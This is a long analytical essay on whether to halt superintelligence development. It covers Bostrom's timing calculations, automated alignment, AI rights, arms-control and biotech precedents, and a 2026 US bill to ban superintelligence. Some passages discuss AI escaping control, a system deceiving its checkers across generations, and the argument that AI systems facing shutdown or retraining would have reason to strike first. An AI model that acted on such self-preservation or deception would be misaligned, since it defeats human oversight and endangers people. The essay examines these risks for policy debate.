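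Narayanan and Kapoor add that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI is a normal technology. Keeping advanced AI in a few hands would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They prefer resilience, meaning institutions that can absorb and recover from many kinds of AI accident and misuse. They have also argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, which directly challenges the claim that a 10% risk is unacceptable.

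Slow adoption protects people only from dangers that depend on adoption. A developer can use a new model on its own research long before hospitals and banks adopt it, and a system that can break into computers can gain access that nobody granted. Miotti points out that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026 because the model could carry out cyberattacks. That episode supports both sides, since the model's abilities created a danger without decades of adoption, but the company could still restrict access, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

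Their objection works well against anyone who claims to know that superintelligence will escape control, but the first premise is only that it might. To defeat that premise, they would have to show that the chance is too small to matter. The unreliability of the estimates does not show this, because the true risk could as easily be higher than the estimates as lower.

### A loss that nobody can undo

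Irreversibility is usually a reason to wait, because a superintelligence can still be built later but may be impossible to take back once built. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objects that waiting is irreversible too. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that went well might cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

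A halt could also become permanent without anyone intending it. Bostrom describes people who always prefer to launch later, so they postpone the launch each time the date arrives. He worries most about a tightly enforced global treaty, because development could not then continue anywhere. He also doubts that a misaligned superintelligence would certainly kill everyone.

These points weaken the second premise less than they first appear to. Survivors under a machine's control could no longer correct the mistake, whereas people living under an overlong halt could still lift it, although lives would have been wasted by then. Bostrom's strongest point is that waiting does irreversible harm to particular people, which supporters of restraint have to weigh.

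### Safeguards that might arrive in time

AI systems might solve the alignment problem themselves. Developers would first build a system about as good at research as a human expert, check its work, use it to align a slightly more capable successor, and repeat the process. If this worked, a short pause might be enough, and a long halt would delay the help that researchers need. Bostrom argues that safety researchers now have to work with weaker precursors, but once a highly capable system exists, they can study it directly and use its abilities. He expects rapid progress for weeks or months after that, followed by slower gains.

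Scher and colleagues concede that automated alignment might work if developers were far more cautious than they are now, but they doubt it for two reasons. Early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and systems strong enough to solve it are more dangerous to build. Developers also need either early systems that are already aligned or a way to get honest work from misaligned ones. Errors could also accumulate as each generation of systems aligns the next. If each of ten generations had an independent 2% chance of a serious, unnoticed failure, the chance of at least one would be about 18%. Better checking in later generations could lower that figure, but a system that deceived its checkers could pass the fault on to its successors.

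The disagreement also affects when to stop. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues aims to halt development before anyone builds a system that can automate AI research. Supporters of automated alignment want such a system, kept under guard, to do alignment research. A government cannot fully satisfy both. The choice depends on whether people can check alignment research that they could not have done themselves, and difficulty with checking is also why confidence in an off-switch is missing.

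Defensive technology offers another safeguard. Its supporters would use AI to strengthen computer security, detect new diseases and protect infrastructure before attackers exploit the same advances. Scher and colleagues reply that attack sometimes takes far fewer resources than defence, with biological weapons as a possible example, and that attackers may move first even where defence eventually wins. This is a persuasive argument that protection would have gaps, but it does not show that a gap would lead to extinction. Against a superintelligence, defenders would probably need an AI system of similar ability and would have to be sure that it obeyed them, the same problem RAND found with a hunter-killer AI.

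In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that people and highly capable AI systems with different goals would face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking even though both would prefer peace. People could switch the systems off or retrain them, which would give the systems a reason to strike first and people a reason to act before the systems did. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. The two sides could then trade, and each would lose the gains from future trade if it attacked.

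To illustrate with invented payoffs, suppose mutual peace is worth 3 to each side, a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5 and leaves it with 0, and mutual attack gives each side 1. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If trade adds 4 to the value of mutual peace, staying at peace with a peaceful partner is worth 7, more than the 5 from attacking. Mutual peace is now stable, although a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. If trade added less than 2, attacking would again be better whatever the other side did.

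The proposal has the advantage of not requiring perfect alignment. But the payoffs could change as the system became more capable, because it would need people's work less and be more likely to win a conflict. Even someone who is better at everything gains from trade because their time is limited, but a machine that can copy itself is less limited in this way, and it might value the land and electricity that people use more than anything they could sell. Courts could not protect people's property from a system able to overpower the state. Legal rights are therefore a more plausible safeguard with systems near the human level than with a superintelligence. An AI system with its own money would also have more means to resist restrictions.

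None of these safeguards is certain enough to refute the third premise. All three deserve work, and restraint could give alignment researchers and defenders more time. A halt conflicts directly only with the part of automated alignment that needs more capable systems.

### Stopping before it exists

Barnett and Scher list the feasibility of a halt first among the assumptions that readers might dispute. Feasibility is partly political (whether enough states would agree) and partly technical (whether anyone could enforce the agreement). As Bourgon conceded, the political will does not yet exist. Whether societies have managed anything similar is a historical question.

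The technical case rests on the narrow supply chain for chips and the visibility of large data centres. Miotti adds that a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, or 243 over five years. On that estimate, a halt that restricted chips but not algorithms would protect less each year, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict some research.

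An attempt to stop could also backfire. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways, including work moving to less careful countries and a national-security exemption shifting AI into the military. If a pause stopped large training runs while chips and algorithms kept improving, developers could combine several years of improvements as soon as it ended, and the sudden jump might be more dangerous than steady growth. Restrictions on chips and research would reduce this danger but require more surveillance. Scher and colleagues accept that a leader could abuse such powers, but they argue that the present course is worse because between one and ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence.

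Bostrom sees more promise in a leading developer using its lead to pause for extra safety work. The pause would end on its own when a competitor caught up and would need no new enforcement agency. However, he notes that current leads are only a few months. Scher and colleagues would stop earlier, because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear.

### What waiting costs

Bostrom first compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful launch would give them the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, raising that average to about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, launching increases life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. Even if success added only 20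 years, launching would increase life expectancy at any risk below one third.

Few people face that choice, because they could also wait while the technology becomes safer. A simpler version of his later models shows the trade-off. In it, a successful superintelligence would end ordinary mortality for everyone at once, and a failed one would kill everyone at once. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of a world population of about 8.2 billion. Roughly 7.5% of the people alive today would therefore die during a ten-year wait.

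If the risk of failure is 20% now, launching immediately saves 80% of existing people on average. If ten years of safety work would cut the risk to 5%, waiting saves more people: 0.925 × 0.95, or about 88%. If the work would cut the risk only to 18%, waiting saves fewer: 0.925 × 0.82, or about 76%. Waiting saves more people than launching now only if the risk after ten years is below 13.5%.

| Measure | Launch now, 20% risk | Wait ten years, 5% risk | Wait ten years, 18% risk | Waiting pays if the later risk is below |
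|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing people saved, at the present death rate | 80% | 88% | 76% | 13.5% |
| Existing people saved, at Bostrom's 2.5% death rate | 80% | 74% | 64% | no level |
| Chance that humanity survives, with other extinction risks of 0.1% a year | 80% | 94% | 81% | 19.2% |

The second row shows how much the result depends on the death rate. Bostrom converts 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, so 22% of people die within ten years. At that rate, a ten-year delay would not be worthwhile even if it removed the 20% risk completely. His rate gives people the right average lifespan, but it puts too many deaths in the first decade because much of the world's population is young. The present death rate is therefore a better guide for a delay of about ten years.

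The choice of death rate also changes the best launch date. In Bostrom's basic model, it is best to wait until the risk falls to (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r), where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate afterwards, and r is the continuous rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. If the risk shrinks by 10% a year, r is about 0.105. With Bostrom's death rate, the cut-off is 18.6%, and a risk that starts at 20% reaches it in about eight months. With the present death rate, the cut-off is about 6%, and the same risk takes about eleven years to reach it.

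The starting risk matters just as much. By this measure, someone who puts it at 5% should never accept a ten-year delay, because more people would die while waiting than safety work could save. Someone who puts it at 95%, closer to the view of Yudkowsky and Soares, should accept the delay even if it lowered the risk only to 94%. Much of the disagreement about the harm of waiting is therefore about the first three premises.

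In Bostrom's fuller models, a preference for benefits that come sooner usually lengthens the best delay, because it reduces the value of a very long life, but it can shorten the delay if life after superintelligence would be much better. Aversion to gambling with one's life also lengthens the delay. People who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. When Bostrom assumes that safety progress speeds up once the system exists, the best plan in many cases is to develop it quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth."

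Less capable AI could also reduce the harm from waiting. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments developed without superintelligence would justify longer delays. If Aguirre is right that safer systems could deliver most of the benefits, fewer people would die during a halt that still allowed medical AI. Halving the death rate, for example, would raise the break-even risk in the first row from 13.5% to about 17%.

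All of these results count only people who are already alive. Bostrom chose this restriction deliberately, and he wrote in the foreword to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had set aside an analysis aimed at minimising existential risk. Counting future generations can reverse the answer. In the case where ten years of waiting cuts the risk only from 20% to 18%, delay harms existing people more than it helps them, but the two-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival also benefits everyone who would be born later. If each future person counts as much as each existing one, delay becomes the better choice once about 17 billion future people are at stake, which is roughly 130 years of births at the present rate.

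Someone who cares mainly about the long-term future would compare AI risk with other threats to humanity's survival, as in the last row of the table. On this view, an individual's death is a loss but does not end humanity. If other extinction risks total 0.1% a year, an invented figure, waiting ten years adds a risk of only 1%, so waiting is worthwhile even if it only reduces AI risk from 20% to 18%. It stops being worthwhile if the other risks exceed about 0.25% a year. This does not favour waiting forever. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the same two dangers and reports surprise at how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

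Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any policy, but critics expect people to use it to justify policies anyway. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's calculation refutes one argument for restraint, the claim that any substantial risk of extinction is obviously too high whatever the benefits. There is still a good case for delay when safety is improving fast enough, and a strong one for people who give weight to future generations. Nobody has measured how fast the risk is falling, or shown that it is falling at all.

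### Postponing control or replacing it

Most supporters of a halt expect people to build superintelligence eventually. Barnett and Scher would keep a halt in place for decades or centuries if necessary, but not forever. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending a halt, including an alignment field with years of proven success, agreement that its methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no end date, but as Bostrom reads them, they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay.

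A halt of this kind postpones the need for technical control. When it ends, people will still have to rely on alignment or an off-switch, though they will know more if they used the time well. Alignment may also not be enough. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence gives to whoever uses it, including the power to create dangerous technologies. That danger would remain even if the system were perfectly obedient, so some of the institutions behind a halt might have to outlast it.

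Only a permanent ban would replace technical control, and it would have to work for much longer than a temporary halt. A ban with a 1% chance of collapsing each year would have a 90% chance of lasting a decade but only a 37% chance of lasting a century. A permanent ban would also give up the benefits of superintelligence. But a halt meant to last until researchers find a convincing way to verify that a superintelligence is safe could also become permanent, because nobody knows whether they will ever find one.

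## Whether societies have stopped a technology before

History can partly test the premise that people can still stop the development of superintelligence. Governments and scientists have delayed, limited or abandoned many technologies, some of them valuable. Holding back a technology is therefore not radical or unheard-of, contrary to a common assumption described in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). But most of these efforts were easier than a halt on superintelligence would be, because they kept an existing weapon from spreading or reduced its stocks, and a few failures did not make the whole effort worthless. Only a few tried to stop people from building something for the first time.

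### The spread of nuclear weapons

In March 1963, when the world had four nuclear powers, Kennedy (1963) said in *The President's News Conference* that he was haunted by the feeling that there might be 10 by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. More than sixty years later there are nine, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's summary of its yearbook.

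Kennedy was warning of what might happen without a ban on nuclear tests, so the gap between nine and 20 does not measure what any treaty achieved. American and Soviet negotiators disagreed at the time over whether to allow seven inspections or three, and they never settled it. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, and left underground tests legal.

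The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets five members keep nuclear weapons but has them promise to work towards disarmament. The other members promise never to acquire any, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency audit their nuclear material. Many states had a reason to cheat, since a bomb can protect a weak country from a strong one. Iraq ran a secret programme while inspectors visited its declared sites, and the agency learned how large it was only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

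Even so, most states that considered a bomb ended up without one. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas, a researcher on law and technology, counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. The treaty was only part of the reason. The United States promised to defend many of its allies, which gave them a substitute for their own bomb, and enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make without large industrial plants.

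The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop the states that already had nuclear weapons from building more. The world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), before later treaties helped bring it down to roughly 12,000. That decline may be ending. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the number of warheads available for military use increased by about 130 in the year to January 2026. In May 2026 the treaty's members ended a review conference without a final document for the third time in a row.

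### Arms treaties with and without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it and then expanded its own weapons programme, partly behind a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after the director of a Biopreparat institute, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

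One of the programme's senior scientists, Ken Alibek, later said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, neither side could prove that it was complying. The convention's members spent six years negotiating an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose commercial and military secrets.

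The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks the stocks and chemical plants that members declare. The OPCW announced in July 2023 that its members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Undeclared weapons are harder to find. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, and OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons again in 2017 and 2018. Banning chemical weapons was easier than banning nuclear weapons would be, because gas is of limited use against troops with protective equipment and the major powers had better weapons.

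Inspectors had much more access under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. Inspectors watched the destruction and visited bases at short notice. Each country also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories to check what left. Both governments accepted these inspections even though each had reason to hide a few missiles. Both also kept other nuclear weapons that could hit many of the same targets.

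The INF Treaty's inspection rights ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty. The treaty is good evidence that rivals will let foreigners inspect sensitive military sites when both want the agreement. It is weaker evidence that inspectors could verify a halt on research, because missiles are large objects that they can count.

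### The end of New START

New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. It came into force in 2011 and capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. On-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. After that, the American government could say only that Russia may have exceeded the limit by a small number of warheads during parts of 2024, according to *The Aftermath*, an analysis from the Federation of American Scientists.

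The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe the central limits for another year without verification. President Trump called this a good idea but never formally answered, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026). He said he wanted a better treaty instead, and his officials wanted any future deal to cover China's growing arsenal and Russia's shorter-range weapons. China refused to join disarmament talks, arguing that the two largest nuclear powers should cut first. Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament on 11 February that Russia would stay within the old limits only as long as the United States did.

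The limits did not collapse when they lost legal force, but they now depend on how each side reads the other. SIPRI expects the United States and Russia to deploy more warheads in the coming years. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and pledged a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. Washington and Moscow have negotiated about these weapons for more than half a century and know how to count them, yet they let the last treaty lapse without a replacement.

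### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restrains a profitable civilian industry by phasing out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, so companies and governments had a financial reason to resist the treaty. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and these countries have phased out about 99% of the controlled chemicals.

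Several conditions made this possible. Chemical companies could develop substitutes and profit from selling them. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and richer members paid into a fund to help poorer ones switch. British scientists had published evidence of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, while the damage was still reversible. United Nations assessments now expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

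Members of the Montreal Protocol report their own production of ozone-depleting chemicals, but scientists can also measure these gases in the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted. A secret AI project could be harder to detect because it might leave only indirect signs, such as its electricity use.

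### Biologists who held back

In July 1974 a group of American scientists led by Paul Berg asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread disease. Nobody checked compliance, and scientists competing for discoveries had a reason to carry on. Berg later wrote that everyone observed the moratorium. About seven months later, some 140 participants at a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with safety rules. Low-risk work could restart in ordinary laboratories, riskier work needed stronger containment, and the most dangerous experiments remained off limits. The American government issued formal guidelines in 1976 and loosened them over the following years as the feared harm did not appear.

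Asilomar is the best precedent for a short pause with a condition for restarting. Recombinant DNA research was a small field, its members knew one another, and most of its commercial value was still to come. Genentech, the first large biotechnology company built on the technique, opened in 1976, after the moratorium had ended, so researchers did not have to maintain the pause while investors waited for a return.

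Heritable genome editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit, is a less clear case of restraint because one researcher went ahead with it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited the practice. Grace counts it as a striking example of restraint because countries barely pursue it, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to hold back.

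The norm against heritable human genome editing has largely held since He Jiankui's experiment, but it did not prevent that first violation, and outsiders learned of the experiment only after he had started the pregnancies. That failure affected a few children. Punishing the first developer of an uncontrollable superintelligence afterwards would be useless.

The most recent case is mirror life. The molecules in living cells have a left-handed or right-handed form, and a mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, which could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They asked researchers not to build them, and funders not to pay for the work, unless compelling evidence showed that they would not be dangerous. Some of the 38 had been working towards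 mirror cells. The group thought the technology was at least a decade away.

The effort to prevent mirror bacteria resembles the proposal to stop superintelligence more closely than any treaty does. Scientists want to stop the bacteria before anyone creates them, on largely theoretical evidence, because their release might be irreversible. But the scientists are giving up much less than AI developers would. Chemists can still make individual mirror molecules for medicines without creating a living cell, and no company's future depends on mirror bacteria. It is also too early to know whether the restraint will last once somebody can build one.

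### Abandoned technologies and selection bias

Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, held back or abandoned. His Verfassungsblog essay lists radiological "death dust" weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft, and the physicist Edward Teller's plans for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Treaties or fear of the risks stopped some of these technologies, while cost, political instability or quarrels between officials stopped others.

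The research group AI Impacts, where Grace works, has studied fewer cases in more depth. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* compares three:

- Geoengineering, meaning deliberate intervention in the climate, might be worth $1–10 trillion a year in reduced warming for $1–10 billion a year. Scientists and activists have prevented even much of the research.
- Nuclear power expanded in many countries, but Italy banned it, and safety regulation raised the cost of building an American plant about tenfold.
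- Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, might have brought forward the deployment of COVID vaccines by more than a month. Ethical norms and review boards kept companies from using them until regulators had approved several vaccines by other means.

The main objection to such lists is selection bias. People often drop technologies because they work poorly or are unprofitable, so a list of abandoned technologies will include many of these. Maas, for example, attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to the more masculine image of petrol cars, but poor batteries could explain much of it. These cases do not show that a government would give up a useful technology, such as an effective weapon.

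AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because it would harm others. This definition is meant to exclude bad investments, but the project's three detailed cases do not clearly meet it. Much of the benefit of nuclear power would have gone to the public as cleaner air, and a vaccine company might have earned little extra by finishing a month earlier. AI Impacts estimates that the real temptation may have been anywhere from $10 billion to $1 trillion, and considers this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt its conclusion.

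Both collections also start from technologies that people held back, so researchers cannot use them to estimate how often restraint works. The 160 cases might come from 200 candidate technologies or from 20,000. To estimate the success rate, researchers would have to list technologies that looked both valuable and dangerous at some past date, regardless of what happened next, and count how many went ahead. The total of 160 is also uncertain, because Maas says that many of his cases need much more analysis, and AI Impacts marks some of its own as not yet investigated.

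Maas argues that another bias runs in the opposite direction. People remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop, but proposals that nobody built get little attention, and historians may wrongly assume that they were never practical. He is probably right that people underestimate how common restraint is, but it may still be rare among technologies as lucrative as AI. The collections of cases refute the claim that every valuable technology is inevitable, but nobody can use them to calculate the odds of a halt.

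Past cases are more useful as evidence of how restraint works. AI Impacts notes that regulators are blamed for approving something harmful and get little credit for approving something good, so they tend towards caution even when delay is expensive. Limiting a technology's use can also slow its development. Limits on nuclear power, for example, gave builders fewer chances to learn how to make plants cheaply. But norms can weaken quickly. When the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold after two years.

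### Superintelligence among the precedents

The table compares the cases by what made restraint easier or harder. The ratings are rough, and those for superintelligence and mirror bacteria are partly forecasts.

| Technology | Capable actors | Economic and military value | Ease of detection | Substitutes | Harm visible before it was irreversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Four states in 1963, potentially dozens later | Low economic, very high military | Moderate: large plants and tests are visible, small stocks are not | Protection by an ally | Yes, from 1945 |
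| Missiles under INF and New START | Two states | Low economic, high military | Good with inspectors | Other nuclear forces | Yes |
| Biological weapons | Many states, perhaps small groups | Low economic, uncertain military | Poor | Nuclear and conventional weapons | In part: an epidemic might outrun the response |
| Chemical weapons | Many states | Low economic, modest military | Moderate | Conventional weapons | Yes |
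| CFCs | Chemical companies in many countries | High economic, low military | Good, from air samples | Yes, at a bearable cost | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | A small research field | High but mostly in the future | Poor | Safer experiments | The feared harm did not appear |
| Heritable genome editing | Many laboratories and clinics | Uncertain | Poor before birth | Embryo screening, for many diseases | Yes for society, no for the first children |
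| Mirror bacteria | None yet | Low so far | Poor | Mirror molecules made chemically | Perhaps not |
| Superintelligence | None yet, a few developers near the frontier | Potentially very high for both | Moderate for large training runs, poor for algorithms | Less capable AI, in part | Perhaps not |

Frontier AI most resembles nuclear weapons in the number of actors and the equipment they need. It requires scarce chips and large facilities, and AI Impacts expects the lessons of nuclear power to transfer better if that remains true. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* adds that governments can prevent an innovation much more easily than they can prevent an existing design from spreading. Nobody has a working superintelligence to copy, so a halt now would have an advantage that the Non-Proliferation Treaty lacked.

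That advantage is smaller if legal, profitable work can bring people close to the forbidden technology. Maas finds that restraint by a single country was easier when a technology took many uncertain steps to build and earned nothing along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He thinks these conditions are absent or weaker for AI. Each better model can earn money before anyone reaches superintelligence, whereas a partly built mirror bacterium has no commercial value. Data centres would also be harder to inspect than nuclear building sites, because one training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine.

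The number of failures that people can tolerate matters even more. Most past harms grew with the amount of the technology in use, so a ban that stopped nine-tenths of it prevented much of the damage. AI Impacts warns that one powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case even regulation as successful as nuclear regulation would not be enough. Suppose ten developers could build a superintelligence and each independently has a 75% chance of abstaining. The chance that all ten abstain is only about 6%. For that chance to reach 90%, each developer would need about a 99% chance of abstaining. The independence assumption is too pessimistic if one treaty restrains everyone, and too optimistic if one defection provokes others.

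Supporters of a halt reply that the incentives would change if people understood the danger. Grace argues that a machine likely to destroy its maker is worthless, so economic incentives would lead someone to build it only by mistake. The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It likewise argues that the obstacle is people's failure to see the threat, not an inability to regulate, and points out that private companies cannot enrich uranium without government oversight, however useful the energy would be. This is a fair answer to the claim that competition makes AI unstoppable, but it requires every capable developer to believe that the machine would probably destroy them, and one who thinks the risk is 10% may still want to gamble.

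Visible harm created such shared beliefs in several of the earlier cases. Hiroshima and the ozone hole persuaded people who would have ignored a theoretical argument. Accidents with weaker AI systems might do the same. AI Impacts finds that opponents of a technology still cite disasters decades later, but also that the public's reaction is hard to predict or steer. After Chernobyl, many people concluded that nuclear power should end, rather than that reactors should be made safer.

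Past violators also went years before anyone exposed them. The Soviet biological programme ran for 14 years after the convention came into force before Pasechnik defected. Scientists took about six years to report the new CFC-11 emissions, and the United States took roughly as long to publicly accuse Russia after the first suspected tests of its forbidden missile. The world could absorb these delays because the violations left everyone able to respond. A halt that exposed violators this slowly would fail if a secret project could build a superintelligence in two years.

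## What exactly would be forbidden

Before inspectors can look for a secret AI project, governments have to agree on what counts as one. They have to choose which activities a restriction covers and how long it lasts. Slogans such as "pause AI" or "ban superintelligence" leave most of this unspecified.

### Pause, halt, ban and pacing

Pacing means deliberately slowing development. A pause stops development for a limited time or until a stated event. A halt has no fixed length and lasts until agreed safety conditions are met. A ban is a legal prohibition with no built-in end, so lifting it takes a new law or treaty.

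These measures can have very different effects. If the computation used in the largest training runs kept doubling every six months, roughly its recent rate, it would grow 64-fold in three years. A pacing rule that allowed one doubling a year would cut this to eightfold. A one-year pause would cut it to 16-fold if growth then resumed at the old rate, but by less if developers caught up afterwards. A halt on larger runs would allow no growth. A ban on superintelligence with no other limits sounds harshest but could restrain developers least, because it would allow the full 64-fold growth as long as nobody built superintelligence in that time.

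In 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the laboratories did not act quickly. A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) for a moratorium on new AI data centres quotes the letter.

The draft bill also quotes the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The signatories call for a prohibition on building superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and keep the system under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. According to Scher and colleagues, tens of thousands of people have signed the statement. They wrote their draft treaty to describe what such a prohibition could look like in practice.

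The signatories are asking for a halt rather than a permanent ban, because their "prohibition" could be lifted, but only with both scientific consensus and public support. Public opposition could therefore keep it in place even after scientists agreed. The statement they signed does not specify who would measure the consensus or how much dissent it could contain. It also restricts nothing short of superintelligence, so a company could train larger and larger models and break the rule only with the last one. This vagueness probably made it easier for people with different views to sign, but a regulator would need a more precise rule.

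### Drawing the line by capability

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has a similar aim. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it in the US Congress on 23 September. The bill would ban the development and deployment of artificial superintelligence, and would pause work on advanced AI until a new federal regulator was running and had set safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

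The pause would end once the regulator had written its rules, whether or not anyone had learned to control a superintelligence. It could end within months if the regulator quickly wrote weak rules, or last indefinitely if Congress never funded the regulator.

The regulator would be a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of the bill, the department would monitor frontier systems at every stage. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the rules could spend up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) defines as a legal action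 that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

The bill had little chance of passing when Sanders and Casar introduced it. Republicans controlled Congress, and the day before, President Trump had told the United Nations General Assembly that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Sanders and Casar hoped Democrats would make the bill a priority if they won back both chambers in the November midterms. Some current employees of AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, supported the bill.

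What the bill would forbid depends on its definition of superintelligence, which Sanders and Casar have described in two ways. Their summary includes any system that shows, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks. Their 23 September press release, reprinted as Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, includes a system that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. Both versions also include any system that could disempower humanity, however capable it is overall.

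Suppose that mental work divides into 100 kinds, and a model does 60 of them at least as well as people do, including 30 that it does better. The model probably counts as superintelligence under the summary, since 60 kinds are a broad range. It does not count under the press release, because it does better than people at only 30 of the 100. The result also depends on which people the model is compared with, since a model can write better contracts than the average adult and worse ones than a specialist lawyer. Today's best models could plausibly count under the summary if they are compared with average adults, but they are much less likely to count under the press release if they are compared with experts.

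A court would apply the text of the Act rather than a summary or press release. But legislators need to know which meaning they are voting for, because the same penalties apply under both readings. On the broader reading, the department would have to destroy models already in everyday use, and their makers could be dissolved for keeping them. On the narrower one, the permanent ban would not cover those models, although the interim pause would still stop developers from improving them.

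The word "superintelligence" may also become harder to use in legislation. Common Dreams reported that Trump had announced that American government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". A law that banned superintelligence without defining it might then seem to ban all AI.

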